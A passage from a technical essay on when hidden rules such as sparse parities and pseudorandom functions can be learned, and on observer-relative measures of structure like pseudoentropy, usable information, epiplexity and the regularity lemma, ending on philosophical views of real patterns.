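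The test can also miss small signals. If guessing is right half the time, accuracy measured on a million examples has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, so an edge much smaller than 0.1 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. The eight-round edge of 1.4 points is easy to see, but cryptographic security claims concern advantages many orders of magnitude smaller. *Cryptanalysis via Machine Learning Based Information Theoretic Metrics* (2025) proposes using machine learning to evaluate any cryptosystem from known plaintexts and their ciphertexts. Such a method could expose a weak cipher, but a score at chance level would not show that a cipher is strong.

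Failures are more informative when the same method succeeds on easier versions of the problem. Gohr's scores fall steadily as rounds are added, so chance-level accuracy at ten rounds would probably reflect a shrinking signal and not a badly trained network. The lattice attacks show a similar decline as secrets become denser. However, this evidence covers only one family of attacks. It does not rule out success by a different method, such as the three-round test for AES, that relies on a regularity the network could not have used.

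## What makes a hidden rule learnable

Ordinary training on random inputs and their labels cannot feasibly find a parity of 10 hidden bits out of 1000, because the gradient carries almost no information about the hidden set. Other learners can easily find the same parity by getting more informative examples, choosing their own inputs, running a different algorithm or knowing part of the answer. Most of these advantages disappear when the hidden rule is a pseudorandom function.

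### Worked steps

Suppose the hidden set contains ten positions, including 17, 204 and 388, and each example shows the multiplication as well as the label. The example first gives bit 17, then the product of bits 17 and 204, then that product times bit 388, and so on through all ten bits. When a language model writes intermediate results like these before its answer, researchers call them a chain of thought.

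Each running product is the previous product times one new input bit, so multiplying two successive products cancels the factors they share and leaves the new bit. A learner can compare the result with each of the 1000 input bits. The right bit matches in every example, while a wrong one matches half the time. Ten steps with 1000 candidates each require 10,000 comparisons, instead of a search through 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten bits. After 24 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates that still match is about 0.0006.

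*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient training can exploit this. With worked steps, a simplified one-layer transformer learns a parity of k out of n input bits from a number of examples roughly proportional to n. Without them, a network of the same size needs a number exponential in k if it goes through the data only a few times. This lower bound does not assume that the learner uses averages. It holds because a network with much less than nk bits of memory cannot store enough about past examples to identify the k bits. The network could represent the parity without steps, so its only difficulty is finding it. In experiments with 100 input bits, a one-layer transformer with worked steps learned parities from k = 20 up to k = 100. Without steps, training exceeded its limit of ten million examples once k reached 4.

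Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, arranged the steps as a tree. Their network multiplies the hidden bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one number remains. To multiply two values, each 1 or −1, it averages them and applies a function that sends 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1. This gives the product because the average is 1 or −1 if the values agree and 0 if they differ.

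A single gradient step on slightly more than n² examples provably finds every pair if the network is given the correct earlier results during training, a practice called teacher forcing. A network that has to build on its own earlier results needs log₂ k steps, plus a filter that blocks each level of the tree until the level below it is reliable. In both cases, training compares every intermediate result with its correct value. On 64-bit inputs with k = 32, which allows 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets, both methods learned the parity from 100,000 examples. A network trained only on the labels made no progress. A network with supervised steps but without teacher forcing or the filter never learned to predict the final label, because its early mistakes spoiled the later steps.

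Worked steps help less if their order varies. If each example multiplies the ten hidden bits in a random order, the new bit at a given step comes from position 17 only one time in ten, so its correlation with bit 17 falls from 1 to 0.1. A few thousand examples are still enough to detect that correlation. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers trained on 100-bit inputs took longer to learn from mixed orders than from one fixed order.

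### Training on answers alone

Only someone who knows the hidden set can write these steps. A model that writes its own steps and is rewarded only for the final answer still has to search for that set. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows this for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs earn. The earlier bound on the gradient's signal applies when only the final answer is rewarded, but the paper's simplified transformer learns the whole chain in one update when each correct step is rewarded.

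Supervising the intermediate steps during training helps a model learn a hidden rule, even if it doesn't write them out afterwards. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained on parity with only the final answer as a target scored 66% on eight bits and 50% on anything longer, even with extra blank positions to compute in. Other models didn't write out the steps either, but were trained to predict the running result at each position, and 15 of 18 scored at least 99.7%.

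Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, start with every step visible and remove one level of the tree at a time, over log₂ k stages. By the end, a network with log₂ k layers computes the parity in a single pass.

Worked steps can also be rare in the training data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the parity of all 50 input bits. A quarter of the training sequences showed the running products, and the rest gave only the answer. After nearly 13 million sequences, the models wrote out the correct products about a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed the answer. Each model's most probable output was always a guess without the steps, so accuracy stayed at 50% when the researchers used that output.

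Rewarding correct answers fixed this quickly. Long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time, so long responses make up 25% of all responses but 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, of the correct ones. Once their share passes one third, the most probable output is a full chain of steps, and accuracy jumps to 100%. Each round of training on the model's own correct responses doubles the odds of a long one, so nine rounds would be enough even if only one sequence in a thousand included the steps. The initial training data must still contain enough worked examples for the model to learn from, which becomes impossible if their share is exponentially small in the number of bits.

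### Skewed inputs

A learner can also find the hidden set without any steps if the input bits are not evenly split between +1 and −1. Suppose each bit independently has mean m, so that m = 0.9 means +1 with 95% probability. If position i is in the hidden set, multiplying the label y by x_i cancels one factor, and the average of x_i·y is m^(k−1). The average of x_i times the average of y is m·m^k, or m^(k+1). The covariance of the two is the difference,

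m^(k−1) − m^(k+1) = m^(k−1)·(1 − m²).

If position i is not in the set, x_i is independent of the label and the covariance is zero.

For k = 10 and m = 0.9, the covariance is about 0.074. With 3,000 examples, the random error in each estimate is about 0.0075, so the ten hidden positions are easy to tell apart from the other 990. The covariance falls quickly as the inputs become more balanced. At m = 0.5 it is 0.0015, and finding the set takes roughly ten million examples. At m = 0.1 it is 10^−9, and finding the set would take more than 10^19 examples. At m = 0 it is zero. For k = 10, the covariance is largest when m is close to 0.9, and for larger k the best m is closer to 1. With the best choice of m, the covariance shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

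Skewed inputs reveal which bits matter, but a network trained only on them may not learn the whole rule. At m = 0.9, a network can be right about 92% of the time by answering +1 when all ten hidden bits are +1 and −1 otherwise, because two or more of the bits are rarely −1 at once. On balanced inputs, this method is right about half the time.

### Curricula

A curriculum solves this by starting with skewed inputs and then moving to balanced ones. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel proved that SGD trained this way learns a k-parity with d^O(1) computation, where d is the number of input bits. The exponent does not grow with k, whereas it does when training uses only balanced inputs. The method needs a source of labelled examples with any chosen skew. They also showed that a curriculum fails on some functions whose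 rule changes with the number of −1s in the input, if its stages include too few examples with the relevant numbers of −1s.

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) showed that the order of the examples alone can affect which parities a network learns. The training data mix skewed inputs, which contain few −1s, with balanced ones. A two-layer network that sees the skewed inputs first can learn parities that no fully connected network learns from the unsorted mixture in the same number of steps. If 1% of the examples are skewed, with m = 0.9, averaging over the whole mixture cuts the difference between the hidden and irrelevant bits' correlations with the label from 0.074 to 0.0007. Counting −1s separates the two kinds of input, since a 1000-bit input has about 50 if it is skewed and 500 if it is balanced.

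A curriculum can also let the model develop its own intermediate steps. Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, trained a one-layer transformer on parities of 10 hidden bits out of 20. In the first phase, only the first input bit varied and the rest stayed at +1. Each later phase let one more bit vary. Each phase also gave the model one more "thought", a list of numbers that it computes and then reads back as input. The training targets contained only final answers.

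In each new phase, the parity changes by at most one factor, so the model can combine its previous result with one new bit. It stayed near 100% accuracy through all 20 phases. With the same curriculum but no thoughts, accuracy fell steadily as the parity grew, and with neither the curriculum nor thoughts, it stayed at 50%. An ordinary program could check all 184,756 possible sets almost instantly.

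Gatmiry and colleagues found the same dependence on both ingredients in a task where the model must decide which of two points in a network can be reached from a given start. Accuracy was 99.9% with thoughts and a curriculum of lengthening paths, but close to 50% with either one alone. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that on a similar task, reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers leads a simple transformer to a step-by-step method if the data include enough short problems. Learning becomes infeasible as the share of short problems goes to zero.

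### Staircases

Another way to see why skewed inputs help is to write each bit as x_i = m + z_i, where z_i has mean zero. For a parity of two bits, the label is

(m + z₁)(m + z₂) = m² + m·z₁ + m·z₂ + z₁·z₂.

If m is 0, only the last term remains, and neither bit alone is correlated with the label. If m is not 0, the label also contains single-bit terms, which a learner can find first. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) uses this expansion to explain why training should begin with inputs that contain few −1s.

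Some rules have such lower-order terms even when the inputs are balanced. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions such as

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

The label here is a sum, not a single +1 or −1. It correlates with x₁ but with no other single bit, so x₁ is easy to find. Multiplying x₁ by each of the other 999 bits and comparing the products with the label then reveals x₁x₂, and repeating this with x₁x₂ and the remaining bits reveals x₁x₂x₃. Finding all ten bits takes about 10,000 comparisons, as it does with worked steps. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that a form of layer-by-layer gradient training learns such functions in polynomial time. In their experiments, standard networks trained with SGD learned them too.

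A staircase is a different rule from a pure parity, although its last term is one. Without the intermediate terms, the learner again has to search through sets of bits. With y = x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀, it finds x₁ immediately but then has to find the other nine bits together, from 2.6 × 10^21 possible sets. The staircase result helps explain why gradient training finds some complicated rules, but the others remain as hard to learn.

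### Choosing inputs and running programs

A learner that can ask for the label of any input can find a parity without a network. It can set every bit to +1 except bit 17, and the label will be −1 if position 17 is in the hidden set and +1 if it is not. Repeating this for each of the 1000 positions determines the set. A random example has only about a 10^−298 chance of being one of these inputs.

Queries also work when some labels are wrong, whereas Gaussian elimination fails. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. To test position 17, the learner picks a random input, asks for its label, flips bit 17 and asks again. If both labels are right, or both are wrong, they differ exactly when position 17 is in the set, so each pair gives the correct answer 82% of the time. A majority vote over 70 pairs for each position takes 140,000 queries and finds the whole set with probability above 99.9%. The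 method works equally well if the set has 500 positions, although no known method can learn such a set from random noisy examples in a feasible time.

If the labels contain no noise, a learner can keep its random examples and switch to Gaussian elimination, as an AI system that writes and runs code could. The system must first suspect that the rule is a parity, but testing this takes little computation. Random labels would fit some parity about one time in a thousand with 1,010 examples, and about one time in 10^15 with 1,050. If the rule were of a different kind, the same program would almost certainly find that no parity fits, and the system would have to think of another family of rules.

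### Keys and hints

A learner who knows the hidden set doesn't need to search for it, and partial knowledge shortens the search. If someone reveals seven of the ten positions, about 1.6 × 10^8 sets remain, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds.

Each revealed bit of an AES key halves the number of keys left to try. A machine that tries 10^18 keys a second needs about 18 seconds to try them all if 64 of the 128 bits are known, but some 40,000 years if only 28 are known. A hint about how the key was chosen can help just as much. If a program generated the key from a 32-bit starting value, only about four billion keys are possible, whatever the key's length.

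### Why most of this fails on pseudorandom functions

If the assumption behind a pseudorandom function holds, no efficient learner without the key can learn it, even by choosing its own inputs, which is enough to learn a noise-free parity. Skewed inputs and a curriculum do not help, because a learner that chooses its inputs can skew and order them itself. If some skew exposed a correlation between one input bit and the function's value, the learner could use it to tell the function from a random one, which the definition rules out. Running code or training a model that invents its own intermediate steps does not help either, because a learner that does so is still efficient.

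For the same reason, a pseudorandom function has no usable staircase. A function of 128 bits that outputs +1 or −1 has 128 correlations with single bits and 8,128 with products of two bits. With a million examples, an observer could estimate each of these to within about 0.001. If any were as large as 0.01, she could distinguish the function from a truly random one, whose correlations are typically about 5 × 10^−20. By definition, no efficient observer can do this to a pseudorandom function. The same test works for products of three or four bits, so a learner has no first term to build on.

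Worked steps help because they reveal the key or its equivalent. Tsilivis and colleagues note that a learner given all the intermediate computations can efficiently learn any yes-or-no function that is efficient to compute, including pseudorandom functions. AES begins by XORing the block with the key, so anyone who sees the block and the result of this first step in a single worked example can recover a 128-bit key by XORing the two.

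In the tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, the first step replaces the key with one of two strings, depending on the first bit of the input. Two worked examples, one for an input that starts with 0 and one for an input that starts with 1, reveal both strings, which are enough to compute the function on every input without the key. Similarly, attacks that measure a chip's power use work by recovering information about intermediate values that the cipher was supposed to keep secret.

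Without the key or a leak of this kind, a learner can succeed only if the construction has a flaw. Tao and Barkeshli's model of a 20-bit generator failed until they used a training curriculum, which worked because the generator was small and had regularities the model could learn.

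## Measuring structure relative to an observer

Gaussian elimination easily finds a parity over ten hidden bits that ordinary training cannot, so the amount of pattern in a data set seems to depend on the observer. Several measures from information theory and cryptography take an observer's computing limits into account, but they disagree even in simple cases, such as the output of a pseudorandom generator that stretches k random bits to n. The AES string is such an output, with k = 128 and n close to a million, if AES is as secure as cryptographers believe.

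### Entropy, program length and pseudoentropy

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits that the best code needs to report which outcome a random source produced. If no two seeds give the same output, the generator has 2^k equally likely outputs, so its entropy is k bits, or 128 here. The best code sends the seed. Shannon's theory allows the sender unlimited time to work out the seed from the string.

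Each output has a time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t, of at most k + c, where c is the length of the generator's program. With the compact AES code described earlier, k + c is about 8,000 bits. Neither measure reflects that someone without the key cannot tell the output from a million coin tosses.

Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby used a measure that depends on the observer's computing power, called pseudoentropy, to prove that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator. A source has pseudoentropy m if no efficient test can distinguish it from a source with entropy at least m. No efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's n-bit output from n fair coin tosses, which have n bits of entropy, so the output has pseudoentropy n. For the AES generator, that is about 7,800 times its Shannon entropy.

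A variant that goes back to Andrew Yao measures how far an efficient program can shorten typical outputs if a second efficient program must be able to restore them. The second program can easily restore an output from its seed by running the generator. The difficulty is in shortening the output, because the first program has to find the seed. If it could shorten the generator's outputs noticeably more often than sequences of coin tosses, it would be a test that distinguishes the two. So by this measure too, the output contains nearly n bits.

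### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what an observer can predict. The observer has a fixed family V of predictors. Each predictor reads an input x and assigns probabilities to the possible values of y, and it can also make a prediction with no input. A predictor that gave probability 1/8 to the value that occurred pays log₂ 8, or 3 bits. H_V(Y) is the lowest average cost that any predictor in V achieves without the input, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average cost with it. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

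I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed spread, it is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

Let V contain all efficient predictors, and let X and Y be the first and second halves of the AES string. The first half almost certainly determines the key, so it carries 128 bits of Shannon information about the second half. The usable information is close to zero, because no efficient predictor without the key does noticeably better than chance. If X is instead the key and Y the whole string, the mutual information is still 128 bits, but the usable information is nearly a million bits, because the key reduces the best efficient predictor's log loss from almost a million bits to zero.

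Usable information can therefore exceed Shannon information, and computation can create it. In Shannon's theory, processing X can never increase its information about Y. Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with RSA. Each ciphertext determines its message, so the two carry the same Shannon information about the message's topic. But a language model can predict the topic only from the decrypted text.

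### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues wanted to separate the random content of data from its structure. Their models are programs that can do two things within T(n) steps: draw a random n-bit string, and compute the probability P(x) of any given string x. For a random source X, the best model P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average cost of encoding an outcome. If two models tie, the shorter one wins. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is its average encoding cost. This is the total description length from the first section with a time limit added.

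For n coin tosses, the best model gives every string the same probability, so the entropy is about n bits. This model is a very short program, so the epiplexity is a small constant. A source that produces either 0101… or 1010…, each with probability 1/2, also has a short model, but its entropy is only about one bit.

For a pseudorandom generator, the obvious model is a program that picks a random seed and runs the generator. This program draws samples correctly, but computing the probability of a given string requires determining whether any seed produces it. No efficient program can do this, so the process that generated the data is not among the allowed models.

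Finzi and colleagues prove that no allowed model does much better than the uniform one. A model saves t bits on an n-bit string if it gives the string probability 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so a model can save at least t bits on at most 2^(n−t) strings, a fraction 2^−t of the total. Checking whether a model saves at least t bits on a string is an efficient test. If no efficient test has an advantage greater than ε, the model saves at least t bits on the generator's output with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Summing over t, the average saving is less than 2 + nε bits, so the entropy is above n − 2 − nε.

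The total description length under the uniform model is n bits plus the model's own constant length, and the total under P* can't be longer. The encoded data takes up almost all of P*'s total, so the program itself is at most a constant plus nε bits long. If n is a million and no efficient test has an advantage above 2^−40, nε is about a millionth of a bit. By this measure, the generator's output has almost no structure.

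The table compares the measures for a random seed and for one fixed seed. In each row, c is the length of some fixed program.

| Measure | Output from a random seed | One string, seed fixed | What the time limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | k | 0 | nothing |
| Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | at most k + c | at most k + c | printing the string |
| Pseudoentropy | n | about 0 | the tests |
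| V-entropy, efficient predictors | about n | 0 | the predictors |
| Time-bounded entropy | about n | about 0 | the model |
| Epiplexity | constant | about k + c | the model |

### Unknown keys and known strings

When the seed is random, the test, predictor or model has to be chosen before the seed is drawn. It must work for all 2^128 seeds, so any search for the right seed happens while it runs and is limited by the bound on its running time. When the seed is fixed, the minimum is taken over all fast programs, including one with that seed written into it, which counts even if nobody has found it.

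Suppose the source always produces the same string x₀, which is the generator's output for a seed s₀. The uniform model has a total description length of n bits plus a constant, or about a million bits. Another model contains the generator's program and s₀. It regenerates x₀ and assigns probability 1 to a string that matches it and 0 to any other. This model is fast, is about 8,000 bits long, and encodes x₀ in log₂ 1 = 0 bits. For most seeds no program does much better, because there are too few short programs. So the epiplexity of x₀ is about 8,000 bits and its time-bounded entropy is about zero. The string counts as pure structure, although the generator's output counts as pure noise under the same measure when the seed is random.

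A model could also leave out 20 bits of the seed and try all the million or so completions each time it evaluates a string. The model would be 20 bits shorter, but encoding x₀ would take 20 more bits. The time limit determines how many bits can move from structure to entropy in this way. To move all 128, the model would have to try every possible seed.

Usable information leads to the same conclusion about a fixed string, because Xu and colleagues require that an observer can always ignore the input. If a predictor in V assigns a set of probabilities for one input, V must also contain a predictor that assigns those probabilities for every input. So if V can compute the generator's output from any seed, it also contains a predictor that always answers x₀, and the V-entropy of x₀ is zero.

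Measures designed for single strings have a different problem. Moshe Koppel's sophistication splits a near-shortest description of a string into a program that halts on every input and the data it reads. The length of the shortest such program is the string's amount of structure. Finzi and colleagues show that this measure fails if a time limit is simply added to the description. The program can then be a general interpreter with a timer, which reads the real description as data and stops when time runs out. This interpreter has the same length for every string, so every string gets the same small amount of structure. For x₀, the time-limited measure puts the seed in the data, whereas epiplexity puts it in the program.

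Finzi and colleagues also use fixed keys to prove that epiplexity can grow without limit if one-way functions exist. Their source produces a random m-bit input x together with F_K(x), where F is a pseudorandom function and K is a fixed m-bit key. A program containing K is m bits long, plus a constant, and encoding x takes another m bits. There are fewer than 2m programs of at most log₂ m bits. If one of them matched the keyed program for a noticeable share of keys, it could be used to efficiently distinguish F from a random function. So each matches it for only a negligible share of keys, and for at least one key none of them does. The best model for that key is therefore longer than log₂ m bits.

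The proof does not identify such a key. Its logarithmic bound is also much smaller than the growth that Finzi and colleagues estimate for natural data. The bound is small partly because the assumption guarantees only that each program's share of keys is negligible, so the argument can rule out only polynomially many programs at once. If the share were as small as 2^−√m, the same argument would rule out programs of nearly √m bits.

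### The cost of finding a model

Parities show the difference between a running bound and a search bound more directly. Let X be 1000 random bits and Y the parity of ten of them. Without the input, the best prediction is an even chance, which gives a loss of one bit. A network with 1,024 suitable hidden neurons can represent the parity exactly, so if V contains all networks of that size, some predictor in V reduces the loss to zero, or arbitrarily close to it, and the usable information is one bit. But ordinary training would need more than 10^23 examples to find that predictor. If V contains only linear predictors, the usable information is zero. Usable information therefore depends on what V can express, regardless of how hard the predictor is to find.

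Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from a sample of N examples, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Their estimate uses the best predictor in V for the sample, which they suggest finding by gradient descent. For the parity of ten bits, gradient descent would not find this predictor, and the estimate from the trained network would be roughly zero. The guarantee covers error from limited data but not from a failed search.

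In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) use the measure to look for shortcuts in data sets used to train language models. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. T5 could use 0.969 bits of information from the full text, and 0.289 bits from just the words the two sentences share. The researchers acknowledge that training a neural network does not necessarily find the best predictor in its family.

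Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied the measure to product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They tested how well a language model could predict from a listing whether an AI agent would select the product. The usable information rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. They state that they assume, without a guarantee, that the trained model is the best in its family. The assumption matters little for measuring what such models extract in practice, but it would matter a great deal if someone took a low score as evidence that the data contain no pattern.

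Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity with a limit only on the time a model takes to draw samples and compute probabilities. Usable information also limits only the time needed to use a model, and they criticise it for this, saying that their own approach puts a single bound on training and use. Given 10,000 inputs and their parity labels, a program with the hidden set written into it takes 78 bits plus a constant to write down and nine multiplications to compute each label. It is the best model under even a tight time limit, and the definition of epiplexity puts no limit on the work of finding the set. Training time enters only when Finzi and colleagues measure epiplexity in practice.

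### Measurements that include training

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. The size of a network's stored weights would greatly overstate the information in them, so the researchers describe the training run instead. A receiver with the same random starting weights can repeat the run and obtain the same network. Training a network with N weights on D tokens, the units of text or data that it reads, takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Predicting the test data takes 2N operations per token. Training and prediction must both fit within T.

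In the simpler method, called prequential coding, the sender encodes each training token with the current network, and then both sides train on that token. The total code length is the sum of the losses during training. The estimate of the information in the network is this total minus the code length of the same tokens under the final network. This difference is the area under the loss curve above its final level.

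This estimate can be far too high. Suppose a network trains on 100,000 labels of a parity over 3 of 30 input bits, stays at chance throughout, and then suddenly finds the rule. Each label took one bit to encode before the change and none after it, so the area is 100,000 bits. But there are only 4,060 possible sets of three input bits, so 12 bits are enough to name the right one. Finzi and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic, suitable mainly for rough comparisons between data sets.

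Requential coding, the more rigorous method, trains a student network on artificial tokens drawn from a teacher network. The receiver can use any sample that trains the student properly, so each step requires roughly the number of bits by which the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, plus a small overhead. The method gives an explicit description of the student with a known decoding time, but takes two to ten times as long as the prequential method.

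Counting the student's training time brings requential coding closer to a search bound, but some of the search is still not counted. The teacher can be any network, and the time spent producing it is excluded. Finzi and colleagues usually get the teacher from ordinary training on the real data, but the method would also allow one built by someone who already knew the hidden rule. They also do not count the many trial runs used to choose the network's size and training settings.

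In one experiment, networks were trained to predict elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells (here 64) where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Given the starting row, the network had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the network learned quickly, and the estimated entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the loss did not fall, so the estimated entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 gave a moderate entropy and a high epiplexity.

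The result for rule 30 shows how far the estimates can be from the defined value. A short program that applies the rule 48 times predicts every row perfectly with 3,072 cell updates, which is less arithmetic than one pass through a network with a million weights. Under the definition with any reasonable time limit, the rows after 48 steps therefore contain no randomness once the starting row is known. The measured entropy reflects what this type of network can express and what training finds.

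Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on rule 54 that could compute the intermediate rows one after another. With a small computing budget, these did worse than networks that predicted the final row directly. The epiplexity of the direct networks rose with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The step-by-step networks were probably simulating the rule itself, while the direct networks probably relied on a growing list of moving shapes and their collisions, like Dennett's observer who knows about gliders. More computing power led to a shorter description here, but Finzi and colleagues expect that it will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

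In a third experiment, which required a search while the model ran, networks had to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of rule 30, with h of the starting cells hidden. The computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were trying all 2^h possibilities. On natural data with a fixed computing budget, web text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images counted as random.

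In a footnote, Finzi and colleagues suggest replacing the time limit with a restriction to models that a given optimisation procedure can reach with a given network architecture. Under this search bound, a parity over 10 of 1000 bits would count as noise for a network trained by SGD from random weights on balanced inputs. The definition would also have to specify the starting weights and the training data. Abbe and Sandon showed that specially constructed weights make SGD carry out other learning algorithms, and training on worked steps or skewed inputs lets a network learn the same parity.

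### Indistinguishable from something simple

Instead of measuring how much structure data contain, one can ask how simple a model must be to pass a given set of tests. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, answered this in 2009. Let g be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let F be a family of tests, which are also functions with values between 0 and 1. For every ε there is a function h, built from a number of tests polynomial in 1/ε, such that for every f in F

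|E[g(x)·f(x)] − E[h(x)·f(x)]| ≤ ε.

So no test in F can distinguish g from h, however complicated g is. Computer scientists call this result the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after Endre Szemerédi's lemma in graph theory, which shows that any large graph can be approximated by a simpler one.

A simplified version of one of the two proofs constructs h step by step. It starts with h equal to 1/2 everywhere. If some test f gives E[f·(g − h)] > ε, it replaces h with h + εf and caps values at 1. If the result is below −ε, it subtracts εf instead and raises negative values to 0. Each change lowers the average squared error, E[(g − h)²], by at least 2ε² − ε² = ε². The error starts at no more than 1/4 and cannot fall below zero, so the process stops after at most 1/(4ε²) changes. For ε = 0.01, h needs at most 2,500 tests.

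If g is a parity of ten hidden bits, written as 0 or 1, and F contains only functions of up to three bits, the constant 1/2 passes every test. If F contains all parities of ten bits, the constant fails one of them badly, and the process moves h towards g. The function h therefore depends on F, and it may agree with g on only a few inputs. The lemma only guarantees that no test in F can separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low.

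The lemma proves that h exists and bounds how long the tests run, but it does not bound how hard the tests are to find from data. Each change to h requires a successful test, and if F contains all parities of ten bits, finding one means solving the sparse parity problem. Fixed keys also cause the same problem as before. If g is the first output bit of AES under one particular key, and F contains all circuits above a modest size, then F contains AES with that key built in. The constant 1/2 fails that test, so h has to be close to the cipher itself.

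*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) strengthens the lemma for functions that output several bits and connects it to pseudoentropy. The size of the simulator, the function that replaces g, grows polynomially with 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of output bits. This suits cryptographers who want to show that an attacker who learns a few bits about a secret could have simulated those bits.

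Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, apply the idea to predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. A predictor gives each patient a probability, from which artificial outcomes can be sampled. The predictor is outcome-indistinguishable if no test in a given family has an advantage greater than ε in distinguishing patients paired with their real outcomes from patients paired with artificial ones.

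Suppose that half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no efficient observer can tell which half a patient belongs to. A predictor that gives everyone a 1/2 chance of survival then passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues regard it as the best feasible model, although every outcome is determined.

A medical board that audits the predictor could have one of four levels of access. At the first, it sees only patients and their outcomes. At the second, it also sees the predictions for those patients. At the third, it can request predictions for any patients it likes, and at the fourth, it can read the predictor's code. At the first two levels, a predictor only about 1/ε² times as large as the tests is enough. The condition at the second level is closely related to multi-calibration, which requires, for example, that about 30% of the patients given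 a 30% chance of survival survive in each of many overlapping groups. The first level corresponds to a weaker condition, multi-accuracy, and *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) shows that multi-accuracy is exactly the regularity lemma's form of indistinguishability.

At the two higher levels, the known predictors are much larger. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions, that their size cannot be polynomial in both the size of the tests and 1/ε. They argue that auditors of risk scores used in courts should therefore be able to query the algorithm, since a list of past predictions allows only weaker tests.

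Trevisan and colleagues also showed that a simulator generally cannot be much smaller than the tests it passes. They chose a function g that circuits slightly larger than size s can compute, but that no circuit of size s can approximate well. A test that computes g then distinguishes any simulator of size s from g. A somewhat larger simulator can compute this g exactly, so *Supersimulators* (2025) avoids the limitation by letting s depend on g, up to a limit that is the same for every g. Every function then has a simulator of some size s that passes all tests of size up to s^100.

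The step-by-step construction gives a rough idea of why. If a test of size s^100 exposes the simulator, the construction adds the test to the simulator and repeats with the simulator's new, larger size. Each round lowers the error by at least ε², so with ε = 0.1 there are at most 25 rounds. By then the size may have grown to the original size raised to the power 10^50, so the limit has no practical value. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that the result was already implicit in the work of Dwork and colleagues on tests that can read the predictor's code.

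## Whether reality depends on who can compute the pattern

Usable information, epiplexity and pseudoentropy assign different amounts of structure to the same string because each limits the observer's computation differently. These differences are compatible with Dennett's criterion, under which a pattern is there for everyone even though access to it depends on the observer. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross instead tied reality to what a physically possible device could compute. The newer measures suggest that a pattern is real only relative to a class of observers. The philosopher James McAllister denies that any criterion separates real patterns from the rest.

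Three examples help to compare these views. The first is the million-bit AES string. The second is a list of a million parity labels and their 1000-bit inputs, where each label is the product of the same ten input bits, whose positions are hidden. The third is a ciphertext, made by XORing the million bits of a 125,000-character English text with the AES string. Someone then destroys the key and every copy of the text, so that only the ciphertext survives. A good compression program shrinks English of this length to something like 300,000 bits. Those bits, the AES program and the key would regenerate the ciphertext, so it has a description less than a third as long, although nobody has that description any more.

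With a one-time pad, by contrast, the key is a million coin tosses, as long as the text itself, so the ciphertext is also a string of fair coin tosses. Once the sender destroys the pad, the ciphertext almost certainly has no description noticeably shorter than itself.

### A description that nobody need hold

Under Dennett's criterion, the AES string, the parity labels and the AES ciphertext are patterned, and the one-time-pad ciphertext is patternless. The criterion determines whether a data set contains some pattern, but not whether a particular candidate is one. Suñé and Martínez address this second question, and point out that scientists mostly study partial patterns. For example, geneticists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the letter C followed by G is unusually common, although a complete list of these islands would not be enough to reconstruct a genome.

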